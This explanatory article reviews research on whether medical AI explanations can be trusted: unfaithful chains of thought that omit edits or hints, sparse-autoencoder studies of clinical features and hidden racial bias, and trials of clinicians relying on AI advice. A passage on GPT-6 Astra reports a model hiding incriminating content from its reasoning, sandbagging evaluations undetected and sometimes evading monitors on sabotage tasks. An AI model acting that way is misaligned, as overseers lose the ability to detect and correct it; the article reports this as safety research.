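The 72.9% includes both chains that misdescribe the question, as in the mountain sickness example, and chains that omit something unimportant, so it is not the share of unfaithful chains. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions, and the original answer remained defensible for 98.5% of them, so a model that kept its answer was usually justified. A faithful explanation can also leave out a detail that had no effect on the answer, just as a doctor who sets a broken wrist doesn't write that the patient's sex made no difference.

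The rest of the data is more worrying. The chain included the edited detail in 10.5% of cases. In about another 17%, the answer changed but the chain didn't mention the edit, so it looks incomplete. Chance is unlikely to explain these changes, because Xu and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token every time. However, two of the models account for a large share of the changes. The clinicians examined 75 changed answers and agreed that ten were clinically harmful. In one, changing the patient's age or sex led the model to classify a sepsis-like illness as non-urgent.

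Xu and colleagues then tested whether the models' accuracy depended on their chains of reasoning. They cut, reordered or altered the chain and let the model continue from the damaged version. For 11 of the 14 models, accuracy changed by no more than 1.6 percentage points. But the intact question was still in the text, so a model could solve it again. They also had nine open models answer with and without step-by-step reasoning. The median difference was 0.4 points in favour of answering directly. If a model does as well without a chain, the chain can't be adding much to its accuracy on these questions, though it might in a long, complicated case.

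The size of the models limits what a hospital can conclude. The 72.9% comes from 11 open models with 7 to 14 billion weights, which is small by current standards, and individual models ranged from 26% to 96%. Two of them wrote chains of about 21 words, too short to include much. For the three commercial models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5), the researchers had saved only the answer letters, so they couldn't calculate the figure. They call a chain "decorative" if it doesn't drive the answer, and they point out that an unfaithful chain must also misdescribe what did drive it.

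### A newborn with a heart defect

Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, asked six models to name the key clinical concepts behind their answers to 150 exam questions. They then removed the mention of each concept from the question and asked again. They counted a concept as causal if the answer changed, which happened for only 23.3% of the concepts.

One case, printed in detail with answers from GPT-4o-mini, describes a girl born at 38 weeks with a small lower jaw, a cleft palate and a single large vessel leaving her heart instead of two. Her mother was exposed to lithium during the pregnancy and has a history of alcohol use disorder. The model was asked what further evaluation would most likely find. It chose low parathyroid hormone, which fits DiGeorge syndrome, a chromosome deletion that can affect the face, the heart and the parathyroid glands.

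| Concept the model cited | Answer after removal | Bolla and colleagues' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Congenital dysmorphic features | Unchanged | Not used |
| Cardiac anomalies | Changed to "double bubble sign" | Causal |
| Maternal substance use | Unchanged | Not used |
| DiGeorge syndrome | Changed | Causal |
| Hypoparathyroidism | Changed | Causal |

Three of the five concepts passed, so the explanation scored 0.60. But nearly every row has another possible reading.

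When the researchers removed the jaw and palate findings, the heart defect was still there, and it suggests DiGeorge syndrome on its own. The model could have used both the heart defect and the findings that were removed. The mother's lithium use is probably a distractor. Lithium in pregnancy is associated with a different heart defect, which involves the tricuspid valve, and one of the other answer options appears to be based on that defect. A student who considered the lithium and ruled it out would give the same answer with the lithium removed, so the test can't distinguish a finding she rejected from one she never looked at.

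In the last two rows, the answer changed even though there was apparently nothing to remove. DiGeorge syndrome and hypoparathyroidism are conclusions, and neither term appears in the case as printed. In another test, the researchers had the question reworded three times with instructions to keep all the clinical details, and one rewording changed the answer to a chromosome 5p deletion. If the model's answer is this unstable, almost any edit might change it, so a change after an edit is poor evidence that the model had used the concept.

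### Why a real reason can survive removal

Suppose two findings, X and Y, each point to the same diagnosis. A model might use them in several ways:

| How the model uses the findings | Remove X | Remove Y | Remove both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either one is enough | Same answer | Same answer | Answer changes |
| It needs both | Answer changes | Answer changes | Answer changes |
| It uses neither and recognizes the question | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer |

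Afolabi and Bolla removed one item at a time. Under this test, a model that can rely on either of two findings gets the same score as a model that relies on neither, although the explanation "because of X and Y" is true only of the first. Removing both findings would distinguish the two models, but it could also make their behaviour unpredictable. Barez and colleagues warn that this can happen when an edited chain of reasoning is too unlike anything the model would normally write, and it could also happen with a case that has lost most of its findings.

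Redundancy may also explain a result that Bolla and colleagues call the correctness paradox. In correct answers, 21% of the cited concepts were causal, compared with 40% in incorrect ones. They suggest that models often reach correct answers through shortcuts and then rationalize them. A simpler possibility is that in an easy case, many findings support the same answer, so the model gets it right and would give the same answer if any one of them were removed. Wrong answers come more often from borderline cases, where a small change can alter the answer. Two of their other results fit this explanation. The scores rose with question difficulty, and they were lowest for answers that the model repeated most consistently.

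Some of the changes must also be due to chance. OpenBioLLM, a small biomedical model, gave the same answer in only 73% of repeated runs of an unchanged question, and 28% of its concepts counted as causal. If the removal test was as random as the repeated runs, the model might have scored about the same with nothing removed. Chance explains less of the result for MedGemma, Google's medical model, which gave the same answer in 96% of runs but changed it after 23% of removals.

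Given the 23.3% figure, a doctor who reads "because of the cleft palate" can't infer that the answer would have been different without the cleft palate. She often wants to know this when her next patient doesn't have one. The figure doesn't mean that the other concepts were false reasons.

Bolla and colleagues also compared the reasons that different models gave. Across the 15 pairs, the two models gave the same answer 81% of the time, but their lists of concepts overlapped by only 8.8%. Overlap is the number of shared concepts divided by the number of distinct concepts across both lists, so two lists of five with one concept in common would score one in nine, or 11%. MiniMax and MedGemma gave the same answer 94% of the time with an overlap of 9%.

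Repeated runs of a single model overlapped by only 3% to 14%, so low overlap seems to be normal even when the model and the question stay the same. Low overlap between models therefore doesn't establish that they reach the same answer by different routes. A model may pick five concepts from a longer list of relevant ones, or word the same finding differently each time. Either way, a matching answer from a second model doesn't confirm the first model's reasons, even if it is a sign of reliability.

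### Whether leaving out a hint makes a chain unfaithful

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object to how researchers interpret hint tests. They argue that a chain of thought that omits the hint may be incomplete without being false, because an explanation in words has to compress an enormous amount of calculation.

In a study of three small open models, at least 80% of the chains that led to the hinted answer left the hint out, as is usual in hint tests. Replacing the whole chain with three dots changed the answer in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in 60% of cases in one, so some of the chains affected the answer even though they omitted the hint. The study also found that an omitted hint can act through the chain. For example, a model that has read "a professor thinks this is pneumonia" might write more about the cough, which then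 makes pneumonia a more probable answer. The cough did contribute to the answer, but the chain doesn't show why it got so much weight.

Zaman and Srivastava also ran each question many times. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion and the models had 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint in at least one chain in nearly 90% of cases, while the other two models stayed below 50%. Extra attempts made little difference when the researchers placed the hint in metadata or marked the suggested answer with black squares. They take the result for the professor's opinion as evidence that the chains were incomplete, since a model that was concealing its reasons wouldn't reveal them on another try.

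This is limited reassurance for a doctor, who normally reads only one chain. A model that includes the hint in just 13% of its chains has about an 89% chance of including it at least once in 16 attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). With that model, the one chain she reads would omit the hint 87% of the time.

Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate the problem, but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. That doesn't really answer the objection. Their completeness criterion is a better response. It lets a chain leave out minor calculations but requires it to include the factors that were critical to the answer, and a hint that changed the answer was critical. Zaman and Srivastava are right that a chain that omits the hint may still contain real reasons. But the doctor needs the hint most, since she would learn from it that the tool had repeated her own opinion.

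Training can help. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison in which the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, mentioned hints in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek-R1 still omitted them in 41% of cases.

### What users see of the reasoning

Vendors differ in how much reasoning they display. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length, in September 2024, and showed users a summary while hiding the full chain of thought. DeepSeek displayed the full chain when it released R1 four months later. A clinician may therefore be reading the chain itself, a summary of it, or a short explanation the model wrote in its answer. These can differ. For example, a summary might omit the sentence "the user seems to think this is viral" from the chain.

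The difference also affects what we can learn from the audits. Afolabi and colleagues judged the few sentences that each model returned with its answer. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro generate a longer chain of reasoning first, and that chain may have included the hint. This doesn't help a clinician who sees only the short explanation, but a developer with access to the full chain might catch the problem.

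Even developers may be losing some of that access. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and its *Safety overview* (2026) for the model reports that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that someone who reads the chain is less able to detect misbehaviour. OpenAI found that Astra has more control over what appears in its chain and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation without being detected, and it sometimes got past the monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in ordinary-looking text, and its other tests suggested that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests didn't measure the quality of Astra's medical explanations, but they suggest that newer models won't necessarily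 have more revealing chains.

In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several AI safety experts objected to Astra's use of looped transformers, a design in which the model passes its calculations through the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token, so it can do more of the work without writing any text. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and extending it until nobody can read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called for an industry-wide standard for keeping models' written reasoning readable enough to monitor.

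### What a reader can check

Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026), in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, separate the reasoning that a response expresses from the process that produced it. Medical teachers already judge the expressed kind. One of the instruments that Jiang and colleagues review, Revised-IDEA, scores a trainee's admission note on its summary of the case, its list of possible diagnoses, its explanation and the alternatives it considers. A doctor can read a model's chain by the same standards without believing that it caused the answer. (Whether reading the chain makes physicians more accurate in practice is another matter.)

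For the patient with flank pain, the doctor can first check the facts in the model's written reasoning against the record. If the reasoning includes "normal kidney function" and the record shows an eGFR of 38, she has found an error that may affect the dose, whether or not that line influenced the model's answer. She can then check each step from the findings to the drug. A faulty step doesn't prove that the answer is wrong, since models sometimes still reach the right one, but it is a good reason to work out the answer without the tool.

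Omissions in the chain of reasoning are harder to notice. Suppose the model recommends ciprofloxacin because trimethoprim is dangerous with methotrexate. The reason is true and the argument reads well, but ciprofloxacin can also slow the removal of methotrexate from the body, and the chain may omit this. The clinician needs to look up the interaction in a drug reference, because rereading the chain won't reveal it.

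She also can't tell from the chain whether the flank pain changed the model's answer, or whether flank pain would affect the answer for her next patient. She would need perturbation tests to find out.

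## Looking inside the model

To run a perturbation test, researchers only need to change the text and look at the answer. If they have the model's weights, they can also record the numbers it computes along the way. *Decomposing language models into understandable components*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, describes how a researcher can record every neuron in the network, silence or stimulate any of them, and test the response to any input. A neuron here is one of the numbers that a layer produces. Nobody can do all of this with a living brain. Very little of what researchers have learned this way, however, has reached clinicians.

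### Heat maps and importance scores

Earlier methods scored each part of the input by how much it affected the output. A saliency map colours the highest-scoring areas of an X-ray, and feature-importance scores rank the entries in a patient's record, such as age or blood pressure. A common way to get these scores is to calculate how much the output would change if a pixel or an entry changed slightly. According to the review *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, saliency maps often show only correlations and fail to explain complex reasoning.

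Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues (2021) criticized these methods in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*. A map may highlight the base of the right lung, but it doesn't show what the model picked up there, which could be the haze of a pneumonia or the edge of the heart. A radiologist who sees haze will tend to assume the model used it too. Ghassemi and colleagues concluded that such explanations can't justify trust in a single decision, and that thorough validation is a better basis for using a tool.

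Doctors already accept that a drug can be judged by its results, even if nobody knows how it works. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out its mechanism, because they could see that it helped. The same argument is strong for an AI tool with one job, such as estimating the risk of sepsis. It is weaker for a chatbot that accepts any question, since no test can cover more than a small part of its use. Validation can also miss a fault that runs through all the data. If most of the sick patients in both the training and test sets were X-rayed on the same portable machine, a model could pass by recognizing the machine. Inspecting the model's internal activity might catch that. Nakka (2025) examined a mammogram model this way in *Mammo-SAE* and found several confounding factors that influenced its decisions.

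### Why one neuron has several meanings

It is hard to understand a model by inspecting one neuron at a time, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. Anthropic describes a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The likely cause is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a pattern across several of them. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers separated a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 such patterns, which they call features.

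An invented layer with two neurons and three concepts is enough to show the problem:

| Concept in the text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney disease | 1.0 | 0 |
| Pregnancy | 0 | 1.0 |
| Methotrexate | 0.7 | 0.7 |

Activity in neuron 1 could mean kidney disease or methotrexate, so a researcher has to read both neurons together. Even then, an activity of 0.7 in both could mean methotrexate alone or weaker signals for both kidney disease and pregnancy. Most texts involve only a few of the concepts that a model can represent, so the interpretation with the fewest concepts is usually the better guess, although it would be wrong for a text about a pregnant woman with mild kidney disease.

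### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to make this guess. Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025), in *MedSAE*, trained one on MedCLIP, a model that had learned from chest X-rays and their reports. The method has four steps, and they carried out the first three:

1. **Record the activity.** They ran X-rays through MedCLIP and saved the 512 numbers that it produced for each image.
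2. **Learn the features.** The autoencoder converts the 512 numbers into 8,192 feature values, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original numbers from those values.
3. **Name the features.** MedGemma looked at the images on which a feature was most active and described what they had in common.
4. **Change a feature.** A researcher raises a feature's value or sets it to zero, converts the result back into neuron activity and lets the model continue. If the output changes, the feature can affect it.

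In the second step, training lowers this quantity:

**Loss** = (squared difference between the original and rebuilt numbers) + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first part rises when the rebuilt numbers lose information, and the second rises as features become more active. The researcher chooses λ to balance the two. In the version Renzulli and colleagues selected, about 16 of the 8,192 features were active on a typical image, and they captured 98% of the variation in the original numbers. Some other autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest features and set the rest to zero.

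To check the names, Renzulli and colleagues gave MedGemma each description with a balanced mix of images and asked it which ones matched. Random guessing would be right half the time. They found 21 different descriptions with an accuracy above 70%, the best of which, at 82%, begins "severe pulmonary edema". When they tried to name MedCLIP's own neurons, they found only two. This comparison favours the autoencoder, which had 16 times as many features as MedCLIP had neurons and so had more chances to exceed 70%. A larger share of the autoencoder's features than of the neurons scored highly, but the overall spread of scores was similar. Some of the 21 descriptions are near-duplicates, such as a right-sided pleural effusion "with loculations" and one "with possible loculations". About 30% of the features were dead, meaning they were never active.

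### Why a feature's name is a hypothesis

*Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, treats a feature's description as a hypothesis about the feature's behaviour. A good description should predict whether the feature will be active on a text that the person or model who wrote the description has never seen.

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found feature descriptions that failed this test on hospital notes. A public database described one feature of a Gemma model as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but on discharge summaries it was often active on heart valve replacements and tube changes. Another, described as terms about highway development, was active on the word "bypass". Both descriptions were reasonable for general text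 but would have confused a cardiologist. Ahsan and Wallace had a language model write new descriptions from clinical examples.

People can also check the descriptions given to features, though few studies have asked them to. In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on software that searches medical documents. They gave five medical experts 30 feature descriptions, each with a passage, and asked whether the feature would be active on it. The experts' combined judgment was right for 27 of the 30. However, the 30 features came from the 60 with the highest automated interpretability scores, so the 90% accuracy applies only to the best of 3,072. An automated check of a wider selection measured the correlation between predicted and actual activity, where 1 would be perfect and 0 no better than chance. The correlation was 0.44 on the collection used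 for training and between 0.23 and 0.33 on five others.

A good automated score also doesn't establish that a feature reflects something the model learned. Lamsiyah and colleagues cite experiments in which features from models with random weights, which have learned nothing, scored about as well as features from trained models in several settings.

### Clinical concepts in language models

In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used the diagnosis codes that hospital coders assign to discharge summaries instead of machine-written names. The codes fall into 17 chapters, such as circulatory and respiratory disease. The researchers ran up to 8,617 summaries through each of 11 open models and looked for features that were more active on one chapter than on the rest.

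They scored each feature by its AUC, the chance that it is more active on a random note from its chapter than on a random note from outside it. A useless feature scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The best single features reached 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models. All ten of the best features for each chapter were active on full notes, but in the Qwen models only two or three were active on a bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction", so the features weren't simply tracking disease names. Almost none were active on sentences about geography, sports or food.

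Vaidyanathan and colleagues then asked each model to pick the right chapter for a note while they pushed its activity towards that chapter. In one Qwen model, the average probability of the correct answer rose from 38% to 44%, and random pushes of the same strength did less. They report that the effect held in all 11 models, but in two of the larger Gemma models it was under 0.2 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. In the small MedGemma model, random pushes worked about as well as the right one. When three models wrote diagnoses freely, the push added one or two correct chapters per hundred cases, and the researchers had to supply the right chapter first. Chapters are also very broad, so a doctor can't use a feature for circulatory disease to find out why the model recommended apixaban over warfarin.

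Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite a preprint on variability in clinical reasoning, in which Modi, Krull and Johnson (2026) tested GPT-5 and two open models, MedGemma and OpenBioLLM, on 355 altered versions of cancer cases that physicians had validated. Changing only the format of the prompt could shift the accuracy of cancer staging by more than 50%, and models sometimes gave a definite stage when the case had too little information for one.

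Modi and colleagues then trained sparse autoencoders on 50,000 clinical notes to examine how the models represented the text. In MedGemma, the most active features encoded which words were present, and weaker ones encoded their meaning in context. OpenBioLLM spread this information evenly across its features. If a tool based on MedGemma displayed the model's most active features, a doctor might see little more than the words of her own question. The difference also affected attempts to help the models with retrieved documents, and Modi and colleagues warn that a method that works for one model may harm another.

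### A bias that the written reasoning left out

Internal features can reveal what a model's chain of thought omits. In two Gemma models, Ahsan and Wallace found a feature that was active on "African American" and on conditions more common among Black patients, but also on cocaine use, incarceration and gunshot wounds. They raised the feature's value and asked the models whether patients were at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Raising a feature for white patients changed that share by at most nine points. The prompt required the models to state the patient's race, yet none of the written reasoning gave race as a factor.

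This was an artificial change, so it doesn't show how much race affects the models' answers about ordinary notes. Ahsan and Wallace also tried to remove the bias. When a model invented patients with cocaine abuse, 88% of them were Black, and setting the feature to zero cut this to 46%. But when the models judged real notes or pain cases, setting several race features to zero made almost no difference. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race significantly reduced the bias in four of five tasks but overcorrected in the fifth.

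One possible reason is that realistic tasks mix information about race with many clinical concepts. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026) describe a similar problem in MedGemma-27B, where the tendency to justify a user's wrong hint is spread widely across the model's features. A developer therefore couldn't rely on monitoring one feature to warn doctors that the tool was repeating their own opinions.

### Features in CT and MRI scans

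Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, used 909,873 images from CT and MRI scans. With only ten features, they recovered 87.8% of the performance of BiomedParse, a biomedical image model. BiomedParse had an AUC of 0.907 with all its information, so the ten features reached about 0.80. But random guessing would score 0.5, which is already 55% of 0.907. Counting only the performance above chance, the ten features recovered about 73%.

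Because the tasks involved recognizing anatomy and the collection excluded diseased cases, the result doesn't show that ten features are enough to find a tumour. To check the names, Wesp and colleagues had a separate run of MedGemma choose the right description from five. It chose correctly for 70 of the 100 most interpretable BiomedParse features, when chance would give 20. No radiologist checked the names. In one demonstration, a search for abdominal CT images using BiomedParse's features returned images of the chest.

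### Why little of this reaches a clinician

The most immediate obstacle is access, because many companies don't publish their models' weights. A company can study its own model, as Anthropic did with Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), but a hospital can't repeat that work or apply it to an answer a doctor receives.

Even with the weights, researchers see only part of the computation. *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* explains that each autoencoder covers one layer, so researchers must train another for each additional layer they want to examine. The features an autoencoder finds also leave out some of the activity in its layer. Other methods cover more of the model in less detail. For example, *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language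 Models* roughly maps where five models store knowledge about symptoms, diseases and drugs.

Changing a feature doesn't show what the model normally does, either. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an edit that changed the answer through a route the model hadn't been using. Removing a feature that the model did use can also leave the answer unchanged, because features can be redundant, just as findings in a case can be.

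Autoencoders can also differ between training runs, because training usually starts from random numbers and each run may divide the concepts differently. Vaidyanathan and colleagues trained a new autoencoder on a medical model and compared its chapter patterns with those from an existing one. The average similarity was 0.835, where 1 means identical. This is reassuring for broad concepts, but each pattern combines many features, which may match less well individually. A hospital that had paid experts to name thousands of features might have to pay them again after an update.

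The example closest to everyday practice comes from Bouchacourt and Brison's work on document search, in which someone asked which laboratory tests newborns need while taking oral retinoids. The system ranked a passage about acne patients fourth and the passage containing the answer 23rd. Features for laboratory tests, retinoids and surveillance favoured the acne passage. Only the feature for infant health favoured the right one, and its value for the acne passage was zero. An engineer could use this to improve the search, but a doctor would learn as much by reading the acne passage and noticing that it never mentions children.

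No published trial appears to have tested whether clinicians make better decisions when they can see a model's internal features. Vaidyanathan and colleagues had an orthopaedic resident and a medical student compare pairs of answers without knowing how the model had produced them. The raters preferred the answer with more activity in the relevant concept 56% of the time, which could be chance. Agreement rose to 76% in the quarter of pairs with the largest differences, but that figure is based on only about 50 judgments, and preferring an answer is different from making a better decision with it. Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues (2025) also measured opinions, by surveying and interviewing physicians about several types of explanation in *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support*. To find out whether internal features help, researchers would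 have to show them to some clinicians and not others, and compare the two groups' relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

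## Deciding when to read an explanation, and in what form

An explanation takes time to read, and it helps a clinician only if she decides better with it than with the answer alone. Results from experiments with professionals seem to conflict on whether this happens. Radiologists did best when they saw a model's step-by-step reasoning, while primary care physicians gained least from explanations written by a language model. Much of the conflict comes from differences between the groups in how often the advice was right and in how many correct answers participants could have changed to wrong ones.

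### Radiologists and three forms of advice

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases each. Every case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed their diagnoses in their own words. One group worked without AI. The others saw advice from GPT-4 as a short answer, as a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, or as step-by-step reasoning towards one diagnosis.

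| Advice from GPT-4 | Cases where its first diagnosis was right | Gain in accuracy over no AI (95% confidence interval) | Wrong first diagnoses that radiologists also gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 15 of 20 | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 13 of 20 | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 16 of 20 | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) | 30% |

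Only the group with step-by-step reasoning scored clearly higher than the group without AI. It also scored 7.2 points higher than the short-answer group and 9.7 points higher than the group with the list.

However, each format came from a different prompt, and GPT-4 didn't always reach the same diagnosis. In one case, a 59-year-old woman who has been blind in one eye for years has a mass behind that eye and tumours in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. The correct diagnosis is a melanoma that began in the eye. The step-by-step reasoning gave this diagnosis. The short answer was metastatic cancer, possibly from a melanoma in the eye. The list put metastatic carcinoma first and left out melanoma, so radiologists who saw the list had worse advice as well as a different format.

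The short answer and the reasoning differed in accuracy by one case in 20. If the two formats were otherwise right on the same cases, that extra correct diagnosis could account for at most five of the 7.2 points, and for less if some radiologists could diagnose the case without help.

Spitzer and colleagues tried several ways of separating the effect of format from that of quality. After they adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a right answer were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with a short answer (confidence interval 1.1 to 2.5). This is their best evidence that the format itself helped. They also analysed only the cases where GPT-4 was consistently right or consistently wrong in all three formats, and found no significant effect of reasoning. Accuracy in these cases was 94% with reasoning, 96% with the list, 90% with a short answer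 and 78% without AI. These percentages suggest that only eight cases were left. Nearly everyone who saw advice got them right, so one format could not have done much better than another.

Another analysis adjusted for the radiologists' experience and computer skills. The paper reports that reasoning led the short answer by 7.0 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9, so the difference could be due to chance. But it reports the same figure and interval for reasoning's lead over no AI, which it also gives as 15.1 points. The 7.0 may be the short-answer group's lead over no AI, which would put reasoning about eight points ahead of the short answer. Adjusting for time and text length as well reduced reasoning's lead over the short answer to 2.5 points. Since the reasoning averaged 189 words and the short answer 63, adjusting for length probably removes part of the effect of the format.

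So the step-by-step reasoning probably helped somewhat more than a short answer, but it isn't clear how. Spitzer and colleagues think it helped radiologists spot GPT-4's errors, though their data support this only in comparison with the list. Radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis as GPT-4 in 30.4% of cases with step-by-step reasoning, and in 30.6% with a short answer whose explanation was also wrong.

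If the radiologists had checked the steps, they should also have agreed less often with correct diagnoses when the explanation was wrong. In the reasoning group, they agreed with correct diagnoses 94.0% of the time when the explanation was wrong and 90.8% when it was right. Some of these percentages come from only a few cases, so the small differences mean little, but there is no sign that the steps helped the radiologists decide which diagnoses to accept. Nobody recorded what the radiologists thought before they saw the advice, so we can't calculate relative AI reliance (RAIR) or relative self-reliance (RSR).

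The list led radiologists to repeat far more of GPT-4's errors. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options look like a complete set, so physicians stop thinking of others. The list for the woman with melanoma suggests another possible reason. Its 200 words include findings that support the first diagnosis and reasons why the other four are less likely, but no reason to doubt the first.

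### The same advice with different explanations

Researchers can measure what an explanation adds by keeping the advice the same and changing only the explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did this with photographs of skin. (They are a different team from the Xu and colleagues who edited exam questions.) The paper appeared in Nature Medicine in August 2026 under a new title, according to *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's department of biomedical informatics (DBMI).

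Some participants saw only an image model's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, a set of similar images, or an explanation from GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. GPT-4V wrote reasons for the image model's prediction even when the prediction was wrong.

In the first experiment, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. The table shows how much people's accuracy changed, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's advice.

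| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| LLM explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats that helped most when the AI was right were also the most harmful when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations make people follow the AI more often without helping them recognize its errors.

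LLM explanations had the best overall result because the AI was right five times out of six. Compared with a bare prediction, they added 4.8 points when the AI was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the bare prediction would be better whenever the AI was right in fewer than about 58% of cases (6.5 ÷ 11.3). The AI's accuracy could be that low for unusual moles, and a patient with one might not know it.

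The explanations of wrong predictions rarely contained invented signs. In one case, the AI mistook an atypical but benign mole for a melanoma. The mole's two halves didn't match, and GPT-4V gave this as the explanation. Asymmetry is a warning sign, though some harmless moles have it too. A dermatologist would know that, but a lay person who has just learned the rule would probably find the explanation convincing.

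The second experiment tested 153 primary care physicians on a harder task. They typed up to three diagnoses for each of 12 photographs of conditions such as Lyme disease and atopic dermatitis. Their first choice was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI raised this by 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 with an LLM explanation. Zewe reports in the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. The difference in this sample was 8.1 points, but its confidence interval runs from −4.4 to 20.7, so the explanations may have made no difference.

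Wrong predictions hardly reduced the physicians' accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of resilience. Orson Xu, the lead author, told Columbia DBMI that an expert can test an explanation against what she already knows, while for a less experienced user the explanation may become part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. Each saw two or three images on which the AI was wrong, and at 11.5% accuracy, a typical physician wouldn't have got any of them right on her own. If she followed the AI's bad advice, she replaced one wrong diagnosis with another, and her score stayed at zero.

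Xu and colleagues also gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, who deferred to the AI more than the physicians did. The researchers called a participant deferential if all of her correct answers were on images where the AI was also right. But a physician who ignored the AI and couldn't diagnose the two or three images it got wrong would also count as deferential. The measure mixes deference with lack of skill, which may partly explain why deferential participants did worse before they saw any advice.

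### Wrong advice and experts with more to lose

Experts who start from a high level of accuracy can be much less resilient. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists. It fell less among very experienced ones, from 82.3% to 45.5%.

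In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues tested the effect of errors in a chatbot's advice. Between June and August 2025, they gave 44 physicians in Pakistan 75 minutes to solve six written cases. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training, which included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Half could consult unaltered recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, and the other half could consult versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of each group consulted the recommendations.

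Physicians given the unaltered advice scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, while those given advice with errors scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7) on diagnostic reasoning and 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) on the top diagnosis alone. Since the advice contained errors in only half the cases, the effect in those cases was probably about twice as large, or 28 points on the reasoning score and 37 on the top diagnosis.

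Qazi and colleagues conclude that errors in AI advice degrade physicians' performance even after training. But the trial compared bad advice with good advice, and no group worked without AI. Some of the difference must come from the help that physicians given bad advice missed, not from harm the errors did. If a physician would have got a case wrong on her own, a wrong recommendation didn't cause her mistake. The trial also can't show whether training protects physicians, because every physician was trained.

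*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, describes a larger simulation in which incorrect AI support reduced the accuracy of 223 health professionals significantly below the level they reached without it. The review reports that correct support raised their chance of a right answer tenfold, though the figure probably refers to the odds. It also cites evidence that people defer to a tool more as its output becomes harder to check.

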